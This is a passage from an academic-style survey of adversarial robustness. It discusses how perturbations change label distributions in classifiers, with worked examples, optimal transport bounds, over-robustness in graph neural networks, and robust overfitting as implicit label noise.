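after: 2.94 x₁ − 0.06 S

where 2.94 is log(0.95/0.05). For a typical input of class +1, S is about 300, so the weak features contribute 18 to the log-odds and the strong one contributes about 3. An input with x₁ = 1 and S = 300 almost certainly has label +1 before the attack and almost certainly has label −1 after it. P(X) changes as well. The strong and weak features used to agree 95% of the time and now usually disagree.

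Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with accuracy of at least 1 − δ on clean data has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) against this attacker. With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% accuracy on clean data has at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

Accuracy under attack can't exceed 19% because attacked inputs look exactly like clean inputs of the other class. An attacked input with label +1 and strong feature +1 has weak features that follow the distribution of class −1. Clean inputs with this combination have label −1 and a wrong strong feature, and inputs with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the clean data. A classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data can misclassify at most a fifth of that 5%, so it answers −1 at least four times out of five on this combination. That answer is wrong for the attacked inputs. Attacked inputs with a correct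 strong feature make up 95% of the attacked data, and the classifier gets at most a fifth of them right, which is 19%. Reaching 19% already requires all the clean errors the classifier can make, so it can't gain anything from the remaining 5% of attacked inputs.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. No classifier can be more accurate under attack, since the attacker could also shift the weak features by just η and erase their information. Tsipras and colleagues also study training in a slightly easier version, where η is at least 4/√d. An ordinary support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, is then more than 99% accurate on clean data and less than 1% accurate under attack. Adversarial training gives the weak features zero weight and achieves accuracy p with or without the attack.

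When the accurate classifier changes its answer on an attacked input, it is wrong according to the carried-over label. But the new answer is also the one favoured by the clean P(Y|X), which is well defined here because normally distributed features can take any value. A judge who used all the evidence in the input would therefore side with the classifier, although one who looked only at the strong feature would side with the carried-over label most of the time.

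Whether the perturbation leaves P(Y|X) unchanged or reverses it depends on p, the probability that the strong feature, which the attacker can't change, matches the label. If p were exactly 1, the strong feature would determine the label, the weak features would add no information, and reversing them would be pure covariate shift. If p is below 1, the strong feature can outweigh weak features that contribute 18 to the log-odds only if it is wrong no more than about once in 66 million inputs.

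### Moving the classes until they meet

Optimal transport gives the lowest error any classifier can achieve under attack. An attacker can force an error by moving two inputs from different classes to the same point if they are no more than 2ε apart. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, call such a pair adversarially indistinguishable. The more of the data an attacker can match into such pairs, the more errors are unavoidable.

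To find the best matching, imagine transporting all the mass of one class onto the other. Moving a piece of mass by up to 2ε costs nothing, and moving it further costs 1 per unit of mass. Let D be the lowest possible total cost, which is the share of each class that has to stay unmatched. If the classes are equally common, the lowest achievable error is

(1 − D) / 2

Bhagoji and colleagues proved this for classifiers in general. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* gives a simpler proof for classifiers whose region for one label is a closed set.

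For the two points at −2 and +2, the attacker can't match anything until 2ε reaches 4, so D is 1 and the lowest error is 0 for every ε below 2. At ε = 2 the lowest error jumps to one half. For the two normal distributions, the attacker moves each class ε towards the other and matches whatever overlaps. The unavoidable error is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1 − ε, which is 16% with no attack, 31% at ε = 0.5 and 50% at ε = 1. The sign classifier has exactly this error rate, so no robust training method could improve on it in this range.

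Beyond ε = 1 the lowest error stays at 50%, because a classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time. The sign classifier does worse, with 69% error at ε = 1.5. But that attack reverses the labels, and a refitted classifier can use the reversal. Against a defender who can refit, the attacker would do better to move inputs by only 1, which makes the two classes identical, so the input no longer helps predict the label.

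Frank (2024) finds all the optimal classifiers for the same pair of distributions in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*. For ε < 1, the sign classifier is the only optimal one, apart from trivial differences. At ε = 1, the sign classifier and the two constant classifiers are all optimal, and for ε > 1 only the constant classifiers are.

These bounds are on error measured against carried-over labels, so the classifier with the lowest error need not be the correct rule. In another of Frank's examples, class −1 occupies the interval from −1/4 to 1/4 and has 10% of the data. Class +1 has the other 90%, spread evenly over the rest of the interval from −1 to 1. The input determines the label, so the true rule makes no errors on clean data. With ε = 1/8, an attacker can push half of class −1 (5% of all data) out of its interval and push part of class +1 (15% of all data)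 into it. The true rule then has an error of 20%. A classifier that always answers +1 has an error of 10%, which Frank shows is the lowest possible.

The attacker moves the class −1 inputs between 0 and 1/4 to the right by 1/8, moves the class +1 inputs between 1/4 and 1/2 to the left by 1/8, and makes the mirror-image moves on the other side. Each class −1 input now shares its location with three times as many class +1 inputs. At x' = 0.2, the probability of label +1 rises from 0 to 0.75. Predicting +1 there is therefore optimal under the attacked distribution, even though it misclassifies every input from the minority class. If we instead relabel the perturbed inputs by the true rule, that rule makes no errors and the constant classifier makes many.

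### Core and spurious features

So far the attack has happened when the model is in use. Adversarial training also affects how a model performs under other kinds of shift. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) studies this using a model with two features. The core feature follows a normal distribution whose mean is μ₁ times the label. The spurious feature has mean μ₂ times an attribute that equals the label with probability ζ. One motivating example is Waterbirds, an image dataset in which the bird determines the label and the background usually fits the bird.

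The training data are skewed (for example, ζ = 0.95) and the test data are balanced (ζ = 0.5), so the joint distribution shifts even without an attack. If μ₂ = 2 and the standard deviation is 1, the probability of label +1 given only a spurious feature of 2 is 0.95 in the training data and 0.5 in the test data. A model that relies on this feature will do badly when the correlation disappears.

Wang and colleagues first fit a linear classifier to the clean training data. They then perturb each training input against that classifier, keep its label, fit a second classifier to the perturbed data, and compare the two on clean, balanced test data. This two-stage procedure stands in for adversarial training, which repeats the perturbation at every step and is much harder to analyse. In their results, three things determine whether the perturbation helps:

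- The norm matters. Perturbations in the ℓ∞ norm can raise accuracy on the balanced data. Perturbations in the ℓ2 norm, which limits the ordinary straight-line distance, generally lower it.
- With a moderate correlation, ℓ∞ perturbations help for a wide range of feature strengths.
- With a very strong correlation, they help only if the core feature separates the classes better than the spurious one does. Otherwise they make the model rely even more on the spurious feature.

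A linear discriminant, a simpler fit than the one in the paper, shows where this pattern comes from. It weights each feature by its mean in class +1 divided by its variance within a class. The core feature's mean is μ₁. The spurious feature's mean is (2ζ − 1)μ₂, because inputs whose attribute disagrees with the label lower the average. An ℓ∞ attack subtracts ε from both means, which shrinks the smaller mean by a larger proportion, and leaves the variances unchanged. The model therefore relies less on the spurious feature if (2ζ − 1)μ₂ is below μ₁, and more if it is above.

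With μ₁ = μ₂ = 1, standard deviations of 1, and ζ = 0.7, the core feature has a mean of 1 and the spurious feature a mean of 0.4. A perturbation of 0.2 removes a fifth of the core feature's mean and half of the spurious feature's. Accuracy rises from 83.0% to 83.7% on balanced test data, and from 78% to 80% on inputs whose spurious attribute disagrees with the label. If the spurious feature is stronger and more reliable, with μ₂ = 2 and ζ = 0.95, the means are 1 and 1.8. The perturbation then removes a larger share of the core feature's mean than of the spurious feature's, and accuracy on balanced data falls from about 61% to 59%.

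An ℓ2 attack shifts each feature in proportion to its weight in the classifier. The spurious feature has a larger variance within each class, so its weight is smaller relative to its mean, and the attack always removes a smaller fraction of that mean than of the core feature's mean. This is why ℓ2 perturbations don't help in this simplified version.

In every case, perturbing the training data changes its P(Y|X), which helps only when the new P(Y|X) is closer to that of the test data. The effects are small at these radii, and Wang and colleagues use an even smaller perturbation of 0.01 in their theoretical comparison. Their experiments, including some with ordinary adversarial training, reproduce the theoretical pattern, but all use synthetic data with two features. They acknowledge that how well a feature separates the classes is hard to measure in real data, so a practitioner can't easily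 check which case applies.

### Which features carry over to real data

The least realistic part of these examples is that perturbed inputs from the two classes can coincide. Bhagoji and colleagues computed their bound for pairs of classes in three image datasets, using 2,000 training images from each class. They measured the distance between every pair of images from different classes and found the largest matching among pairs within 2ε of each other. In the ℓ∞ norm, the bound for MNIST and for Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing, is almost always zero until ε = 0.5. At that radius an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which is the image equivalent of moving both classes to 0. For CIFAR-10 the bound stays at zero up to about 0.2, compared with a usual radius of 8/255, or about 0.03.

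A bound of zero means that some classifier could label all of these images correctly under attack. But Frank cites a robust accuracy of only 71% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a leading method, compared with over 99% without an attack. Forced overlap between classes can't explain most of that gap, at least among the images in the dataset.

The true distributions may contain closer pairs than any finite sample does. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* explores this by replacing each image with a Gaussian distribution centered on it. For two CIFAR-10 classes and an ℓ2 radius of 3, the lowest possible error rises from 0 to at least 25% when the standard deviation is half the average distance between images of different classes. That is a lot of noise, and nobody knows how much would represent the real distribution of photographs. The calculation mainly shows how strongly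 the bound depends on what we assume about the distribution between the data points.

Weak features like these also occur in real data. When Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s on MNIST, ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation, much as in their theoretical example. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives more direct evidence, from images rather than single pixels. In its experiment, researchers perturbed each training image towards another class and labelled it as that class, so the labels looked wrong to a person. A classifier trained only on these images still got 43.7% of the original, unperturbed test images right, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also predicts the labels of natural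 images.

This is the strongest reason to think that attacks on real images change P(Y|X) as in the strong-and-weak example. The perturbation moves features that carry information about the label, so after the attack those features indicate the wrong class. The change may be less drastic than in the example, though. The 10,000 weak features there are independent given the label, so their evidence adds up to 18 in the log-odds, but neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and many repeat the same evidence. And if what a person can see in the picture already determines the label, p is effectively 1 and reversing the weak features doesn't change P(Y|X).

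The trade-off between accuracy and robustness also appears in real data. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 92.2% to 86.5% and raised robust accuracy from 0.08% to 57.8%. The robust classifier in their theoretical example loses no accuracy under attack, whereas the CIFAR-10 classifier loses almost 29 percentage points. Real images evidently don't divide into features that an attacker can reverse and features that an attacker can't change.

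It is also unclear at what radius a perturbation begins to change what a picture shows. Tsipras and colleagues used larger radii to make visible changes to images, and remarked that such perturbations could change the true class, which would make training against them impossible. For CIFAR-10 the larger ℓ∞ radius was 0.125, eight times the one they trained with. For MNIST it was 0.3, the same radius at which they had already trained a model with 90% robust accuracy. In the worked examples, a formula gives the true label probabilities at every point, including the points an attack creates. Photographs and handwritten digits have no such formula, so the only way to learn their true labels after an attack is to ask people or to build data whose true labels a computer can calculate.

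## Synthetic graphs whose true labels can be computed

Researchers can build graph datasets whose true label probabilities follow from a formula. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) generated random graphs from known probabilities, attacked them, and calculated the most probable label before and after each attack.

### Attacks on a node's edges

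A graph consists of nodes and the edges that link them. In Cora, a standard benchmark, the nodes are scientific papers and the edges are citations. Each node has features, such as the words in the paper, and a class, such as its research topic. In node classification, a model predicts a node's class from its features and the rest of the graph. The usual models are graph neural networks, which combine each node's features with those of its neighbours.

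The attacker in these experiments inserts or deletes edges at one target node and does not change the features. The perturbation radius is a budget Δ, the largest number of edges the attacker may change. A budget of four is large in Cora, where a paper has 3.9 neighbours on average, because four deletions can cut a typical paper off from the graph. Many attacks limit only the total number of changes across the graph. In Cora, a limit of 5% of the edges allows 263 changes, which the attacker can concentrate on a few papers.

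People can't check by eye whether such a change alters the right label. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, point out that judging whether two graphs look similar is vague and subjective. Researchers have instead compared statistics such as the distribution of degrees (a node's degree is its number of neighbours), but these are a poor guide to labels. Gosch and colleagues take one edge between two nodes of class 0 and another between two nodes of class 1, and swap their endpoints so that both edges link different classes. Every node keeps its degree, but repeating the swap turns a graph in which most edges link nodes of the same class into one in which most link nodes of different classes.

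### A graph with known label probabilities

The synthetic graphs come from the contextual stochastic block model, which theorists still use to study how close graph neural networks come to the best possible performance, as in *Statistical physics analysis of graph neural networks* (2025). The model adds nodes one at a time:

1. Draw the new node's label, 0 or 1, with equal probability.
2. Draw its features from a normal distribution centred on the mean of its class.
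3. For each existing node, add an edge with probability p if the two labels match and q if they differ.

Gosch and colleagues set p to 0.63% and q to 0.15% in graphs of 1,000 nodes, which gives a node about 3.2 neighbours of its own class and 0.7 of the other, as in Cora. Each node has 21 features with a standard deviation of 1, and the class means are a distance K apart. The features are almost useless for predicting the label when K is 0.1 and nearly determine it when K is 5. The researchers generated ten graphs for each of eight values of K and tested models on 1,000 newly added nodes per graph.

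Bayes' rule gives the label probabilities of a new node when the labels of the existing nodes are known. If the two classes are equally large, the log-odds of label 1 are

feature evidence + 1.44 × (class-1 neighbours − class-0 neighbours)

where 1.44 is log(p/q) + log((1 − q)/(1 − p)). The feature evidence for a class-1 node averages K²/2. Take such a node at K = 1, with feature evidence of 0.5, three class-1 neighbours and one class-0 neighbour. An attacker now links it to more class-0 nodes:

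| Class-0 neighbours added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of label 1 | 97% | 87% | 62% | 28% | 8% |

The third edge changes the most probable label. Gosch and colleagues use the Bayes classifier as their label oracle. They also prove that linking the node to the other class or deleting links to its own class changes the classifier's output with the fewest possible edits.

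P(Y|X) is defined for every attacked graph, because every pattern of edges has a positive probability in this model and the features can take any value. The oracle therefore avoids a problem described for the noisy panda.

### Adversarial and over-robust examples

Let f be the model under test and g the Bayes classifier. Gosch and colleagues call a perturbed graph adversarial for f at a node if:

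- f agrees with g on the clean graph,
- g gives the same answer on the perturbed graph as on the clean one, and
- f changes its answer.

A perturbed graph is an over-robust example if:

- f agrees with g on the clean graph,
- g changes its answer on the perturbed graph, and
- f keeps its old answer.

The post office classifier with the 0.60 kg threshold was over-robust in this sense, because it still assigned the light rate at 0.55 kg. A classifier that always gives the same answer has no adversarial examples, but it is over-robust wherever that answer is right for the original input and the perturbation changes the value of g.

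To measure over-robustness, Gosch and colleagues count how many edge changes a prediction withstands, divide by the node's degree, and average over the test nodes. The conventional score R(f) counts every change the prediction withstands. The corrected score R(f, g) stops counting when the most probable label changes. Over-robustness is the share of the conventional score that the correction removes:

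1 − R(f, g) / R(f)

Suppose the attacker may add four edges to the degree-4 node in the table, and the model's prediction never changes. The conventional score is 4/4, but the corrected score is 2/4 because the third edge changes the most probable label. Over-robustness is therefore 50%. If the prediction had changed at the second edge, both scores would be 1/4 and over-robustness would be zero.

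### How often the most probable label changes

Gosch and colleagues linked every test node to Δ nodes of the other class and counted how often this changed the Bayes classifier's prediction. The first two rows below show the classifier's accuracy on clean graphs.

| | K = 0.1 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from features alone | 50.8% | 68.4% | 83.4% | 92.6% | 99.3% |
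| Accuracy from features and edges | 89.7% | 91.7% | 94.7% | 97.4% | 99.8% |
| Label changed, Δ = 1 | 14.3% | 9.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| Label changed, Δ = 2 | 35.9% | 25.7% | 14.1% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| Label changed, Δ = 4 | 76.5% | 66.6% | 47.0% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| Label changed, Δ = degree | 75.7% | 55.4% | 39.6% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| Label changed, Δ = degree + 2 | 100% | 99.4% | 80.5% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

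The last row follows from the formula. If the attack adds two more edges than the node had neighbours, the node's neighbours from the other class outnumber those from its own by at least two, and only strong feature evidence can outweigh that. With Δ equal to the degree, a node whose neighbours all belonged to its own class ends up with a tie, and the features determine its label.

For K up to 3, the number of edge changes needed to reverse the Bayes classifier's prediction for a node grows in proportion to the node's degree and on average does not exceed it. Low-degree nodes are therefore the easiest to relabel, and most nodes in Cora have a low degree. A budget that looks modest for the whole graph can violate the label-preservation assumption at most of its nodes.

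### How over-robust the networks were

The researchers tested six graph neural networks and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that uses only a node's features. They also tested label propagation, which starts from the known labels and repeatedly averages each node's label estimate with those of its neighbours. It can also use a network's predictions as the starting estimates for unlabelled nodes.

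The table gives over-robustness at K = 0.5, with a budget equal to the node's degree. The weak attack links the target to the other-class nodes whose features are most similar to its own. Nettack, a stronger attack, picks edges that make a simpler stand-in network misclassify the target. "LP" stands for label propagation.

| Model | Weak attack | Weak attack, with LP | Nettack | Nettack, with LP |
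|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 35.6% | 14.8% | 26.4% | 6.9% |
| GCN | 30.3% | 20.9% | 11.4% | 3.6% |
| SGC | 29.6% | 18.2% | 4.6% | 1.1% |
| APPNP | 30.1% | 22.0% | 10.1% | 5.6% |
| GAT | 29.2% | 20.5% | 15.1% | 6.8% |
| GATv2 | 29.4% | 20.8% | 12.4% | 6.3% |
| GraphSAGE | 32.3% | 21.2% | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| LP alone | 13.7% | – | 5.4% | – |

The MLP ignores edges, so its 35.6% is the most over-robustness measurable under the weak attack. All six graph networks come close to it. Under Nettack, their over-robustness is much lower because their predictions usually change before the most probable label does. A gradient attack on GCN itself lowers its figure further, to 7.6%. Conventional robustness scores are therefore a reasonable guide under strong attacks but can mislead under weak ones. When the attacker adds random edges to the other class, label propagation looks least robust, but after the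 correction it is the most robust method for K up to 0.5.

Part of the gap between the networks and the Bayes classifier arises because the Bayes classifier uses the known labels of a node's neighbours, while the networks use only the neighbours' features, which are weak evidence of the class at K = 0.5. GCN's clean accuracy there is 71.5%, against 90.3% for the Bayes classifier. Label propagation supplies the missing labels and raises GCN's accuracy to 86.1% while reducing its over-robustness. This suggests that the networks kept their predictions after label-changing edits largely because they were already making poor use of the edges.

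### Why accuracy and robustness don't conflict here

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a distribution on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Gosch and colleagues prove that no such trade-off exists for a newly added node under their definitions. They consider minimising the ordinary error plus a weighted penalty for adversarial and over-robust examples, and adapt a proof from *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*:

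1. If f is itself a Bayes classifier, it agrees with g on every graph, apart from ties that have probability zero. It never changes its answer when g doesn't, and never keeps it when g changes. The penalty is zero, the lowest possible value.
2. A Bayes classifier also has the lowest possible ordinary error.
3. Any classifier that disagrees with it on a set of graphs of positive probability has a higher ordinary error. Its penalty can't be negative, so nothing makes up for the difference.

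Every minimiser is therefore a Bayes classifier, whatever the weight on the penalty. The objective must include the ordinary error, because a classifier that always gives the opposite answer to the Bayes classifier also has zero penalty. Such a classifier never agrees with g on the clean graph, so it never meets the first condition of either definition.

The theorem assumes that the set of available models includes a Bayes classifier, and Gosch and colleagues leave open whether common graph neural networks can represent one. The theorem also depends on the choice of label, and the conflict remains when predictions are scored against carried-over labels. At K = 1, the best features-only classifier is 68.4% accurate however the attacker changes the edges. The Bayes classifier that also uses the edges is 91.7% accurate on clean graphs, but an attacker who adds two more edges than the node's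 degree reverses its prediction for 99.4% of nodes.

### From the most probable label to P(Y|X)

The percentages above measure how often the Bayes classifier's answer changes between the original and the perturbed graph, not how much the attack changes P(Y|X). If labels are reassigned from the clean P(Y|X), the attack is pure covariate shift even if it changes the most probable label of every node.

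With carried-over labels, P(Y|X) can change a lot while few nodes change their most probable label. Suppose the attacker gives every new node one extra neighbour, chosen at random from the other class. At K = 1 this changes the most probable label of about 9% of nodes. Among attacked nodes with three class-1 neighbours, one class-0 neighbour and feature evidence of 0.5, those with label 1 had three class-1 neighbours and no others before the attack. Those with label 0 had two class-1 neighbours and one class-0 neighbour. Weighing the two cases gives label 1 a probability of 91%, compared with 97% on clean data.

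The change is far larger for nodes with three class-1 neighbours and no class-0 neighbours. On clean data, such a node with the same feature evidence has a 99% probability of having label 1. After the attack the probability is zero, because the attacker gave every class-1 node at least one class-0 neighbour. The edges leak the label, much as the fast-gradient-sign perturbations did.

It is also debatable whether the oracle's new answer is the right label. The generative model draws the label first and then the edges, so rewiring a node doesn't change its label. Likewise, a paper keeps its topic when someone inserts false citations, and a model that still predicts that topic is right about the paper. Gosch and colleagues are interested in what can be inferred about a node from the graph, and the reassigned label captures that. The over-robust model is still defective, because it would give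 the same answer for an unattacked paper with identical features and citations, and that answer would usually be wrong.

### Real graphs and later work

The Bayes classifier is unknown for real graphs, so the evidence from them is indirect. On Cora-ML, another citation network, Gosch and colleagues linked papers to more and more papers from one other class until GCN's prediction changed. For papers with a single neighbour, the median prediction stayed the same after more than ten added links. Adding label propagation made the predictions less robust and barely affected accuracy (86.7%, against 87.1% without it). They conjecture that the most robust predictions are over-robust. That is plausible, but if a paper's words already determine its topic, as the features nearly do at K = 5, ten misleading citations should not change a model's prediction.

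Jo and colleagues note that this analysis is not easy to extend to real graphs. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, found that networks on five real graphs kept at least 80% of their predictions after an optimiser replaced the node features with very different ones, but they had no oracle for determining which labels should have changed. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, use a practical response, which is to limit the edge changes at each node as well as in the whole graph. This prevents an attacker from rewiring entire neighbourhoods, though the synthetic results show that changing even one or two edges can change a label.

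Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, use a task where the input fully determines the label. A model must predict which edges belong to a graph's minimum spanning tree, the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all its nodes. Attaching a second graph through a single edge can't change any original label, because the new edge isn't part of any cycle. Attaching it through two edges creates a cycle, and the heaviest edge in that cycle is left out of the tree. They kept the cases where the heaviest edge was an original one, so that exactly one original label changed.

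They then trained a graph transformer to ignore the harmless single-edge attachments. After training, such an attachment changed a prediction on 0.52% to 2.02% of graphs, depending on the training method, down from 2.91%. But the model also responded less often to two-edge attachments that changed an edge's label. It responded at that edge for 66.0% to 79.0% of these attachments, down from 97.6%. Only the test with label-changing attachments revealed this loss, since accuracy on unedited graphs hardly moved and the model still responded to about 99.5% of label-changing edits to the weights inside the original graph.

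The experiment measures a side effect of invariance training, not resistance to an attacker, because these edits were not chosen to fool the model. The loss is avoidable on this task. When Dong and Qin ran the conventionally trained model separately on each part of the graph that no single node's removal can disconnect, harmless attachments never changed a prediction, and the model remained as responsive to label-changing edits as before.

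## Training experiments: inherited labels as label noise

Adversarial training gives each perturbed image the label of the original. If the perturbation has changed the label probabilities, the training data are partly mislabelled. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Double Descent in Adversarial Training*, argue that this mislabelling explains why adversarial training eventually becomes harmful. Their evidence comes from how models learn, because nobody can calculate the true label probabilities for the photographs they use.

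### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training attacks each batch of training images, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD), then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images. Each epoch, or pass through the training set, needs new perturbations because the model has changed.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained image classifiers get worse on test data as training continues, which ordinary classifiers rarely do. They called this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the error on attacked test images reached a low of 43.2% soon after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100. It rose to 51.4% by the end of training, although the error on attacked training images kept falling. On ImageNet, at a radius of 4/255, the same test error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.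 Stopping at the best epoch gave the original PGD method about the same robustness as newer algorithms.

Label noise is a plausible cause of robust overfitting. When researchers flip some labels in an ordinary training set, the test error can fall, rise while the model memorises the wrong labels, and then fall again, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. Rice and colleagues had concluded that double descent doesn't explain robust overfitting, partly because the overfitting persisted when they changed the model's size. But when Dong and colleagues trained for 1,000 epochs, the error of relatively large models on attacked test images eventually fell again. They therefore treat robust overfitting as the early part of a double descent and look for label noise that would explain it.

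### From a changed label distribution to label noise

The noise can't include many flipped labels. Dong and colleagues inspected attacked versions of the most ambiguous training images and found that they still matched their labels, though they were slightly more ambiguous than the originals. They also cite a finding that CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are at least about 50/255 apart, far more than the usual attack radius.

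Their argument is instead about probabilities. They define the true label distribution of an image as the one a group of experts would give it, which makes the experts a label oracle. The perturbed image x' inherits the distribution P(Y|x) of the original, but its own distribution is P(Y|x'). The total variation distance measures the gap:

TV = ½ Σ_y |P(y|x) − P(y|x')|

By the coupling inequality, two random labels with these distributions differ with a probability at least as large as this distance. The inherited label therefore disagrees with a label drawn from the true distribution at x' at least that often. Dong and colleagues call this disagreement implicit label noise.

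Suppose an image is certainly a cat before the attack, and afterwards 90% of the experts would label it cat and 10% dog. The distance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. If all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images change this much, about 5,000 inherited labels will differ from freshly drawn ones, and the exact number will rarely be more than 150 away from that.

This kind of noise differs from flipped labels. In the example, every inherited label is "cat", and only the freshly drawn label varies. A model has to memorise a flipped label as an exception because it contradicts the labels of similar images, whereas an overconfident label need not contradict any other label. Dong and colleagues treat implicit noise as a special case of label noise and infer that it will also cause double descent, but the inequality alone doesn't establish that the two affect training in the same way.

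They derive how large the distortion should be in three steps:

1. The total variation distance is at least the drop in the probability of the original label. (Their proof uses half the drop, which gives a weaker bound.)
2. An attacker who follows the steepest decrease in that probability causes a drop of roughly ε times the slope, if ε is small.
3. Where one label is nearly certain, they assume that the slope is proportional to 1 − q, where q is the probability of the most likely label. They check this for mixtures of normal distributions.

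The lower bound on the noise is then proportional to ε(1 − q), where q is what Dong and colleagues call the data quality. The noise should therefore grow with the radius ε and with the ambiguity of the clean images. The two overlapping normal classes from the earlier example behave this way. Moving an input from 2 to 1.9 lowers the probability of label +1 by 0.004, and moving one from 1 to 0.9 lowers it by 0.023. Doubling the distance moved roughly doubles both drops.

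The lower bound on label noise is zero for the cat, because q = 1 there. The 10% in that example is an assumption, not a prediction of the theory. Dong and colleagues assume that q is close to 1 for most clean images, so the guaranteed noise is small for most of the dataset.

The second step assumes that the attack targets the true label distribution, but real attacks target a model. If the model relies on directions that don't affect the true probabilities, the attack can fool it while P(Y|x') stays equal to P(Y|x). Dong and colleagues give two reasons to expect a change anyway: adversarial examples often fool models with quite different architectures, and people can often see features of other classes in them. The second reason is doubtful at a radius of 8/255, since Tsipras and colleagues used one four times as large to make such changes visible on CIFAR-10.

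The derivation also gives x' the assigned label distribution of x, which can be wrong when several inputs land on the same point. When the attacker moves the two normal classes towards each other by ε = 1, inputs from +1 with label +1 and inputs from −1 with label −1 arrive at 0 in equal numbers. Half the carried-over labels at 0 are therefore +1, which equals the clean probability there, so there is no mismatch. The derivation would instead give the input from +1 its original probability of 0.88 and find a mismatch of 0.38. If CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are 50/255 apart, they cannot meet at a radius of 8/255, so this problem affects the theory more than the experiments.

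### The CIFAR-10 experiments

The most direct experiment removes the interaction between attacker and model. Dong and colleagues perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images once each against a robust model and kept the original labels. They then used standard training to fit a new network to this fixed set for 1,000 epochs. Its test error still showed double descent, so the effect does not require an attack that changes during training.

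For comparison, they added Gaussian noise to the images instead. Even noise of size 80/255, which lowered a classifier's accuracy as much as an attack does, produced no significant double descent. They argue that random noise in 3,072 dimensions is almost always perpendicular to the differences between real images, so it doesn't make an image of a cat more like one of a dog.

The comparison shows that corrupting the input is not enough, but Gaussian noise and attacks differ in more than their effect on the true label distribution. An attack adds features that models associate with another class, and these can conflict with the inherited label "cat" even if every person still sees a cat.

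Two further experiments tested the bound's predictions. Double descent was absent without perturbation and became more severe as the training radius grew. At a radius of about 4/255, the error's second minimum was no higher than its first. The number of attack steps made little difference at that radius, except in very small models. To vary data quality, Dong and colleagues scored each image by the average probability that ten adversarially trained models gave to its label, then selected training sets by score. Double descent became more severe as quality fell. This fits the theory, but the score measures how hard an image is for a model, and a hard image isn't necessarily ambiguous to people.

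The last experiment replaced the labels. Dong and colleagues first trained a model adversarially in the usual way, then trained a second model with the labels

λ · f(x'; T) + (1 − λ) · y

where f(x'; T) is the first model's predicted distribution and y is the inherited label, with all its probability on one class. The temperature T makes the predictions more or less confident, and λ sets their weight. Training a model on another model's predictions is called distillation, and earlier work had used it here with fixed settings. Dong and colleagues chose T and λ to fit attacked validation images. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, at the best and last epochs.

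| Dataset | Inherited labels, best / last | Distillation with fixed settings, best / last | Recalibrated labels, best / last |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.35% / 41.42% | 48.76% / 46.33% | 49.05% / 48.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.79% / 19.75% | 25.77% / 23.58% | 26.36% / 26.24% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.20% / 15.40% | 17.86% / 17.18% | 18.29% / 18.39% |

The recalibrated labels nearly eliminated robust overfitting and left a gap of less than half a percentage point in three other architectures. The improvement at the best epoch was much smaller, under two points on each dataset.

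It is less clear that the new labels are closer to the truth. To fit T and λ, Dong and colleagues used the original label of each attacked validation image as its true label, reasoning that the most probable label hasn't changed. The fit therefore matches the model's confidence to how often it predicts the original label. These models classify only about half of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, so a well-fitted model must have low confidence on many images that a person might find easy. The softened labels may reflect the model's uncertainty rather than ambiguity in the image. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the fit improves the labels only on average and can't correct them image by image.

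### Other explanations of robust overfitting

Tian and Mao (2023), in *On robust overfitting*, directly studied the distribution that results when attacked images keep their original labels. They saved checkpoints of a model during adversarial training and used each one to attack the training and test sets. For each checkpoint, they trained a new model from scratch on the attacked training images, without further perturbation, and measured its error on the attacked test images.

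On CIFAR-10, this error rose from 3.6% at the 80th checkpoint to 23.89% at the 120th, as robust overfitting set in. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 19% to 48.99%. On MNIST, there was no robust overfitting, and the error stayed low. When Tian and Mao strengthened weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, both robust overfitting and the new models' error fell, and when they weakened it, both rose.

The 3.6% error limits how random the inherited labels can be. A new model could predict more than 96% of them from the attacked images, about as well as an ordinary classifier does on clean ones, so P'(Y|X) was nearly deterministic at that point. The attack uses the label, so the perturbation may contain information about it. There could still be implicit label noise, because people might find the attacked images ambiguous. But the radius and the clean data were the same at both checkpoints, so a bound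 that depends only on those can't explain why the later distribution was harder to learn.

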